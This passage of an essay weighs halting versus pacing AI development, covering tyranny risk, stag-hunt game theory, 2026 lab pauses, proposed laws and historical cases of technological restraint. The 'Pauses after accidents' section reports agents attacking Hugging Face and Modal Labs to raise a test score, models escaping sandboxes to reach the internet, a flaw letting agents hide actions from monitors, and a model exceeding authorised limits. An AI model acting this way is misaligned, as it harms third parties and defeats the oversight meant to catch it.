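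Carlsmith criticises some advocates of restraint for demanding something like formal proof of safety before work resumes. If the background risk is real, waiting for the last small improvement in safety can be more dangerous than going ahead. But a later generation could lift an overlong halt and could not reverse an extinction, which is a reason to risk halting for too long, provided that people remain free to end the halt.

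### The fear of a world police state

Some critics doubt that people would remain free to end a lasting halt. The AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks a global government able to enforce an indefinite ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she also regards as an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett thinks ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years, but that a ban would eventually fail without something like a worldwide police state. Research could move to countries with weaker rules, and better methods could let people build dangerous AI on a home computer.

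Bostrom thinks strict global enforcement of a halt might lead towards a totalitarian system, while loose enforcement would leave AI development to secret programmes and the least cooperative countries.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian governments have ended mainly because their later leaders lost faith in the system, often after seeing that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His guess was 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1% if it did not fall.

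These guesses can go into the test for a permanent halt. Suppose a permanent tyranny is worth nothing and the halt has a 25% chance of producing one. The halted future is then worth at most 75% of *V*, even if the world would otherwise be as good without superintelligence as with it. At a launch risk of 20%, the halted future must be worth at least 80% of *V* to pass, so the halt fails. With a 5% chance of tyranny, the halt could pass only if a free halted world were worth at least 84% of *V*. At a launch risk of 95%, the halt can easily pass in both cases.

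The calculation is unfair to the halt in one respect, because superintelligence could also produce a permanent tyranny. Whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could use it to watch and suppress everyone else, and would depend less on loyal police officers. If the calculation subtracts the risk of tyranny from *H*, it should also subtract it from *V*.

Defenders of a halt also reply that the monitoring can be narrow. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would track large groups of AI chips but not home computers. Inspectors have monitored nuclear reactors for decades without turning the world into a police state. Such a treaty would also leave the number of countries unchanged, which matters a great deal on Caplan's figures.

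This reply is strong for a halt that lasts a few decades. It becomes weaker as dangerous AI requires fewer chips, because narrow monitoring would no longer be enough if a laptop could run a dangerous system.

A police state would need willing people too, because an institution can last a thousand years only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping. A widely supported ban with few enforcement powers might therefore outlast a hated one backed by mass surveillance. This fits Caplan's account of how totalitarian governments end, since many had plenty of police when they fell. But surveillance technology may reduce the number of people whose loyalty a government needs, as Tegmark's "1984" scenario assumes.

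Carlsmith, who broadly supports restraint, counts concentrated power among his main worries about an international halt. He thinks the danger is greater if the halt has to allow safety research and eventually let development resume. An agency that only enforces a ban has limited uses for its power, but if it also decides which project may build superintelligence, it could become the most important institution on Earth, and governments would compete to control it. In this respect, a pause that ends with a single approved project may be more dangerous than a permanent ban.

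### Muddling along

Many people assume that a world without advanced AI would end badly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people must either work out how to make AGI go well or wait for the asteroid. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated a roughly 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction, but an over 50% chance that a world without AI would end up dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. A 50% chance over a century is about 0.7% a year, seven times Carlsmith's background risk. But Alexander's figure combines extinction with political and economic decline, from which a country can recover.

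A less dramatic future is also possible, in which regulation stops one field and everything else carries on. In 1978 many people still saw nuclear power as the energy source of the future, but no reactor begun after that year entered service in the United States until 2023. Regulators gradually made new reactors too expensive to build, though people told of this gap in 1978 might have guessed that a war or an economic collapse would cause it. Utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, and the country went on to develop personal computers, the internet and new medicines. Between 1978 and 2023 the American economy roughly tripled in size, and output per person about doubled.

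The restrictions probably made the country somewhat poorer, and they led power stations to burn more coal and gas. Those were real losses, but few people would call those 45 years a catastrophe. A world that halted advanced AI could likewise keep working on fusion power, space travel and protection against pandemics. If output per person grew by 2% a year, people would be about seven times richer after a century. They would still face nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but so would people in a world racing to build superintelligence.

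The nuclear example is weaker evidence about the size of the loss, since other ways of generating electricity could replace reactors. If AI would cure ageing, there may be no other cure soon. The nuclear example also covers only about half a century. It makes a halt of 50 or 100 years look tolerable, but we can infer little from it about whether a society could hold back one technology for a thousand years and keep advancing in everything else.

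Growth may not last that long without AI. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s and then decline, and new ideas have become harder to find, so research needs more and more people to keep progressing at the same rate. MacAskill fears that growth could fade away for these reasons. AI systems that did research could make up for the missing scientists, but a halt might forbid those systems. A civilisation that meant to stop only superintelligence could then slow the rest of its technology too, before it had finished building defences against the weapons it already had.

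## The case for slowing rather than stopping, and whether rivals would slow together

A civilisation that fears superintelligence can slow AI development without giving it up for ever. Carlsmith thinks people should learn how to slow or stop it, do so when the next step looks too dangerous, and continue once it looks safe enough. His main reason is that safety research takes time. If each generation of AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, AI may destroy humanity even though a few more years of work would have solved the problem. He says that people who admit this could happen but reject all restraint are in effect planning to die if it does.

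Carlsmith thinks the case for having the option to stop is especially strong, and calls creating that option "building the brakes". Barnett and Scher propose a similar off switch, but they want a long worldwide halt to follow, whereas Carlsmith mostly thinks in terms of a few extra years.

Some kinds of restraint need only one company or country. A company that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety work and still be first, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also drop out of the race, slowing down even though others will overtake it. Its managers might do this because they refuse to be the people who destroy humanity, or because they hope to reduce the pressure on their rivals. They could still publish safety research. But in a close race the leader has hardly any time to spare, and dropping out does not stop the others.

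Carlsmith therefore also wants collective restraint, in which several competitors slow down because of an agreement, a law or a threat. He is fairly hopeful about laws within a single country. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and a similar body could decide whether an AI company may develop its next system while the companies kept competing. No neutral authority can do this between countries. A world government could, but Carlsmith is not at all sure that creating one would be desirable, even if it made AI much safer.

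### Approving the next step

Carlsmith wants any system of restraint both to stop dangerous development, which he calls "red-lighting", and to approve further steps, which he calls "green-lighting". He pictures developers having to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause in which researchers solve the whole problem. Regulators could adjust the standard, for example if secret projects were catching up with the approved ones.

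He rejects an indefinite shutdown partly because he doubts it would hold for decades. Governments change, many countries could eventually build dangerous AI, and inspectors cannot easily detect research into better methods. If computing requirements keep halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. But research would probably slow during a halt, and Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on chips for at least a few years, perhaps considerably longer.

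If the halt is going to end, people need to use it to learn how to make AI safe. Carlsmith wants them to study real AI systems and have AI do much of the research, because human specialists are scarce and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, since scientists would have to develop the methods, enhance people and then wait for them to do the work.

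He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. That will not persuade someone who thinks a world without it could be nearly as good. His doubts about enforcement are a stronger argument, because they apply whatever people value.

Carlsmith describes one large advantage that a plain ban has over his own system. Under a ban, nobody has to reveal how to build the next AI system, because nobody may build it. Under his system, if the United States asked an international body to approve its next AI system, the inspectors would need to know how it works before they could judge whether it is safe. If some of them came from China, American officials would assume that their most valuable secrets would leak immediately. Leaked methods would also help any secret project, which would shorten the time that the restraint could last.

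The countries could share all their methods freely, but the leading country would give up much of its lead. Carlsmith mentions more neutral inspectors and AI-assisted checks, but he does not claim to have solved the problem, which remains one of his main doubts about international restraint.

Carlsmith is equally critical of people who dismiss restraint as politically impossible, because they assume that politics will stay as it is while AI transforms everything else. He borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. But the Allies were fighting an enemy that had already attacked them. Carlsmith also argues, more modestly, that restraint need not last long to be worthwhile, because the first years of extra safety research would probably reduce the risk most.

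### What the AI companies' staff asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading AI developers and governments slow down or temporarily pause together (Quartz, 2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and his colleague Marina Favaro made the proposal because they feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The company cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doubts that the call was genuine.

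The following month, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In the text Clark reproduces, the signatories say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

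The letter's signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying it believed AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to control its pace. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowing should start now. He thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believed that by 2026 AI had begun to speed up its own development, and existing models had become "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research. He therefore thought that slowing down by an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

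The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its own employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Their governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine this with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States.

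Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and the signatories of the July letter also wanted to realise AI's potential. Both expect AI to keep becoming more powerful, so neither would bring about stable stagnation even if they fully succeeded.

### A game for two countries

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, even though both would be better off if neither did. Carlsmith thinks competition over AI may be less hopeless, because a country that wins the race can still be destroyed by what it builds.

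He imagines two countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%, and the two countries share power in some way.

Carlsmith does not put numbers on the outcomes, but the choice is clearer with some. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world that it leads is worth 1, a shared order 0.8 and a world led by the rival 0.3. Suppose also that if your country rushes, it always gets there first. The expected values for your country are then:

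| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |

If the rival is certain to hold back, you should hold back too, because 0.72 is more than 0.50. If the rival is certain to rush, you should rush. When you are unsure, let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is better if:

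0.72*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*) > 0.50

Holding back is the better choice when *q*, the probability that the rival also holds back, is above about 63%. A government that is 80% sure its rival will hold back should do the same, while one that is only 50% sure should rush, even if the two governments agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence is.

This kind of game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone, so neither wants to wait for the stag unless the other will. Likewise, each country does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to rush if it expects the other to rush. Carlsmith therefore warns that confident talk about a rival's bad faith can be self-fulfilling, because it gives the rival a reason to rush.

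The 63% threshold depends on the assumptions. In an even race, where a country that rushes against a rushing rival has only a 50% chance of being first, rushing is less attractive, and your country needs to be only 46% sure that its rival will hold back. The threshold also depends partly on how good the safety research is. If both countries hold back but waste the time, so that the eventual risk is 30% instead of 10%, your country would have to be 86% sure under the original assumptions.

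Carlsmith mentions an even more hopeful case, in which two rushed projects are so much more dangerous than one that a country should hold back whatever its rival does. With these values and an even race, this holds only if the risk of extinction when both rush is above about 82%, and few governments are likely to believe it is that high.

The stag hunt can break down if a government thinks the danger is small. A shared order is worth at most 0.8, so a government that thinks the risk from its own rush is below 20% would rather win alone. It will rush even if it is certain that its rival would hold back and that waiting would remove all the danger. If it is also confident of winning, it has no reason to want an agreement.

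If the same government expects an even race, it may still want an agreement. Even with no risk of extinction, the race is worth an average of only 0.65 to it, because it might end up living in a world led by its rival, while a shared order is worth 0.8. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat if it could, so inspections and penalties have to deter cheating, as fear of extinction did before. Carlsmith similarly suggests that governments unconvinced by the danger of losing control of AI might accept limits to stop one country from gaining military supremacy.

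### Pauses after accidents

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Carlsmith's terms, it was still willing to burn a lead but no longer promised to drop out of the race. A company in a stag hunt would make the same choice if it expected its rivals to carry on.

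OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Axios, they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test and also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was the closest event so far to the warning shot that some supporters of a ban are waiting for. It hurt nobody and did not lead to a ban, but several pauses followed.

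| Company and month | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the former; the large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
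| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The company also moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the date the company restarted the large run.

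Anthropic announced its own restrictions on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause. The Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, so the company had its own reasons to stop and may not have been matching OpenAI.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

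The public learned of the restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes. No regulator had to approve the restart, so OpenAI decided for itself that it was safe to continue. That is a much weaker check than the approval system Carlsmith recommends.

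Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra held back a release but did not stop the research. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. Keeping a model from the public reduces misuse, but its developer can still use it to help build the next one. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, drew the same distinction in his reply to Amodei's September essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said companies could withhold new capabilities but research was unlikely to slow.

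All the pauses of August and September were unilateral. They show that a leading company will stop for days or weeks when its own systems misbehave, even while its rivals continue. But they are poor evidence about the stag hunt, because a company whose agents are attacking strangers has good reasons to stop whatever its rivals do. It faces lawsuits and cannot safely use the agents.

### A delay without an accident

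Anthropic's delay in November is a better test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

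Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, reports that he puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. The six weeks are a clear example of burning a lead, and may go further than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

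The real loss of time is probably less than six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, on top of dozens who had already moved, and that could slow its progress for longer than the delay. Still, Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two", which is far longer than six weeks.

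Anthropic had also kept selling new models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Freedom Bunker says further general releases are on hold until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by early December. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's, but it was for a future limit on AI, not a delay to OpenAI's current work.

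In that proposal, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks at one level before moving to the next, and the first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing. This is close to a civilisation choosing a level of machine intelligence and stopping there, except that OpenAI expects to raise the limit as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman say they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by creating it.

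The limit needs a measure of intelligence, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the same article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Rivals therefore could not easily check whether they were all below the same limit, and would have little reason to trust one another.

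OpenAI did match one of Anthropic's commitments. When Amodei promised in September to let in outside evaluators, Altman quickly promised the same. Letting in evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, but it could make later restraint easier, because companies are more likely to hold back if somebody they trust can confirm that their competitors are doing the same.

Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico (*Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, 2026). But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Carlsmith expected this problem between hostile governments, but it has already appeared between American companies and evaluators they invited.

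### From promises to law

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law, because an agreement between competitors to produce less, or to produce later, can count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring every company to slow down would remove this difficulty. It would also largely remove the problem of trust between companies in the same country, since each would know that its rivals had to slow down too.

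*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out what such a law should contain. Companies would have to assess risks, let independent bodies test their models and admit embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the release of a dangerous model. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and require stronger safeguards before companies could train or use models above certain capability levels.

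The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much stronger model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the period, and safety work would be partly exempt. The wait would allow at most four to six generations of AI a year, however quickly the models work. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. That hardly limits anything at present, and is mainly useful as a trial of the method.

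Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Thezvi replies that these reasons lead to different conclusions. The fear of authoritarian states is an argument against pausing unilaterally and would be much weaker if every relevant country paused, but the benefits of AI would still be a reason to continue. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by everyone. If he would, a reliable agreement could change his position, as it would for a player in a stag hunt. If he would not, better inspections could win his support for slowing down but not for a halt.

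Thezvi also asks how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely. The company would have to reach that conclusion against its own commercial interests, and the longer it waited, the more it would have invested. An outside regulator with the power to refuse approval would be a better safeguard than a promise to stop.

But critics of Anthropic think regulation would serve the company's own interests. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused it in 2025 of using fear to win rules that protect it from competition. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument about AI is public. The accusation gives smaller companies a reason to distrust restraints designed by a larger one, though it does not show that the risk is imaginary.

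Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill is much closer to a permanent halt than anything Amodei or Altman proposes. Even if it passed, it would bind only the United States, so its supporters would face the same question about foreign rivals.

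### Whether governments would hold back

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law on AI, but President Trump can veto it. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he said in late September 2026 the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then that he would never "stifle" AI.

He did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei welcomed the accord because it supports steps similar to his own. But it is voluntary and does not require anyone to slow down. At most, it could help outsiders find out what the companies are doing.

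If Trump thinks the risk is small and expects America to win, the United States is not playing a stag hunt, and a promise of Chinese restraint would not change his mind. Even if he privately takes the danger more seriously, a Chinese government that believes his public statements should consider American restraint unlikely, which makes it more reasonable for China to rush.

A few days before signing the accord, the American government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement didn't commit either country to slowing down. The talks could still affect both conditions for a stag hunt, because a government that learns about the other's accidents may take the danger more seriously and may be better able to judge whether the other is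 likely to keep a promise.

The terms of any agreement also matter. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its restrictions on chips, which would preserve the American lead. China might not consider that a shared order worth 0.8. Suppose it faces the same risks and values winning at 1. If it values the arrangement below about 0.56, it will prefer to rush even if it is certain America would hold back, because a 90% chance of 0.56 is worth about the same as a 50% chance of 1.

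American officials would worry about the opposite problem. Carlsmith fears that a slowdown could give authoritarian governments time to catch up, and perhaps the secrets they need to do so, and at worst could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. He criticises some people in AI safety for refusing to admit this trade-off. An agreement must therefore give China enough reason to join without making the United States think it has given up its lead, and each side must be able to check that the other is complying.

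## What past cases of giving up a technology show

People have given up promising technologies before, and these cases give some idea of when they do so and how long they keep to it. The cases need careful reading, because people stopped for very different reasons and one of the most famous examples is largely a myth.

### Maas's survey

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected about 160 possible cases of technological restraint. He defines restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. In online comments about the project, he calls the list preliminary and says it includes a subjective rating of how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to AGI. His essay does not explain how he searched for cases, so the list is a poor guide to how common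 restraint is.

Maas's clearest cases are weapons. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. Maas also includes a case from AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

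Other cases on Maas's list are fairly described as delays, but they are not precedents for a deliberate halt because nobody decided to stop. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed earlier that it was possible. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Some of Maas's explanations are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the weak batteries of the time explain it at least as well.

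Maas thinks his list understates how often people show restraint. People remember the weapons that governments built and mostly forget the ones they cancelled. They also tend to assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, because governments would otherwise have raced to build it. So when the real reason was fear, public pressure or a treaty, they mistake restraint for a technical failure.

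He is probably right about cancelled projects. But broken promises can go unrecorded too, because a secret programme looks like compliance from the outside. We also can't work out a success rate from a list of successes without counting the failures. In 1899, for example, governments at The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas, but by 1915 European armies were gassing one another.

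### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. A government that drops a weapon only because it costs too much does not qualify. The project also covers risks that the decision-maker does not believe in, so it is relevant to a company whose managers think their AI is safe.

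AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue last updated in October 2023, lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet (mainly by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere), and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. It also names airships, human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases that the group has not investigated. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then investigate the promising ones.

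*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) concludes from the three cases investigated that social norms can be very strong, especially when the law supports them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would risk not only a fine but also losing its standing with doctors and going out of business. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

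Korzekwa also thinks scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. Climate scientists and activists largely prevented research into geoengineering for decades. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on cooling the planet with particles, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. A small scientific community can maintain a taboo without legal enforcement, though the taboo can end if one respected member breaks it.

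### Five cases compared

| Case | Who held back, and why | Means of enforcement | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | The shoguns, to keep order and preserve class distinctions | Licences, control of gunmaking, severe punishments | About 250 years of control, without a general ban | American warships arrived in 1853 |
| Ming China's ocean voyages | The imperial court, because of cost and court politics | The court stopped paying for fleets | The great state voyages never resumed after 1433 | Private trade became legal in 1567 after widespread smuggling |
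| Biological weapons | The United States in 1969, then most countries, because of low military value and fear of their spread | A treaty without inspections | The Soviet Union broke it almost at once | The treaty is still in force; Russia admitted the breach in 1992 |
| Nuclear power | Regulators, voters and governments, because of accidents, cost and fear of radiation | Safety rules, referendums, closures | 35 years in the United States; since 1990 in Italy | Two new American reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 |
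| Human cloning and germline editing | Scientists and governments, because of danger to the child and moral objections | National laws, funding rules, professional disgrace | No confirmed cloned person so far; edited babies by 2018 | Most of the restraint survived the breach |

### Guns in Japan and ships in China

The Japanese case became famous through *Giving Up the Gun*, a book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In his account, as summarised by Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had defeated swords in Japan by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until Commodore Perry arrived. Perrin took this as evidence that a society can reverse technological change, and thought it also proved that an economy without growth could be prosperous and civilised. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the book but could not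 see how the story proved the claim about growth.

Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject Perrin's central claim, that Japan gave up guns, because the archives contradict it. Peasants kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the local samurai had 200. After the great uprising of 1637–38, the supposed turning point, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

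The shoguns did control guns tightly. From 1607 they restricted official gunmaking, and they later paid some gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made anything. Production at Sakai, one of the main centres, fell from nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year, or perhaps fewer, by 1700. Villages kept track of who could use each gun and took guns away from people they did not trust. Lords and peasants also informally agreed not to shoot at each other, so peasants who brought guns to a protest normally fired them only as signals.

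Maas lists Japan's case as a 250-year ban on firearms, but it is better evidence that people can own a dangerous technology and rarely use it on one another. Such restraint would help little if superintelligence were dangerous as soon as it existed. The case does fit the idea of stagnation in one respect, because gun designs changed very little. Japan had a single dominant government and no foreign wars, so there was little demand for better guns.

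The Ming case is a clearer example of stopping, although the motive was not fear of the technology. Between 1405 and 1433 Admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions for the Chinese court, some of which reached East Africa. The court then ended them because they were expensive, the Mongols threatened the northern frontier, and civil officials resented the power of the eunuchs who ran the fleets.

The Ming court found it much easier to stop its own fleets than to stop private merchants. It had banned private overseas trade on and off since 1371, but merchants turned to smuggling and piracy until officials legalised much of the trade in 1567. By then the Portuguese had settled in Macau. The fleets had depended on the emperor's money, while thousands of merchants could sail small ships for profit. The largest AI training runs are currently like the emperor's fleets because few organisations can afford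 them. If the cost keeps falling, many more will be able to, and a ban will be harder to enforce.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. It also had little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The 1972 convention then banned the development and possession of such weapons but did not provide for inspections, an omission Hughes criticises.

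The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and soon set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed the weapons in secret. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Some of his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The same kind of mistrust makes countries rush in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if it trusted the others to do so.

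No country has used biological weapons on a large scale in war since the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, so the ban may have helped to preserve a taboo against using them. However, it did not stop a major power from building them. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from building it, because a secret project could cause a disaster without anyone deciding to use the system as a weapon.

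### Nuclear power and the Hindenburg

The United States stopped starting construction of new nuclear power stations in 1978, the year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident did not begin the halt, although many people believe it did. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger gives more weight to safety rules that kept changing, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended this or regulators had no reason to keep costs down.

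American reactor construction did not stop completely. Builders began two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, and these entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Apart from those two, Heninger sees almost a moratorium on new nuclear power, though no law imposed one.

Chernobyl had a more direct effect in Italy. In 1987, the year after the disaster, between 70% and 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three referendum questions, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants. A later government tried to return to nuclear power, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Fukushima also led Germany to abandon nuclear power, and its last reactors closed in April 2023. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima. Heninger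 cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

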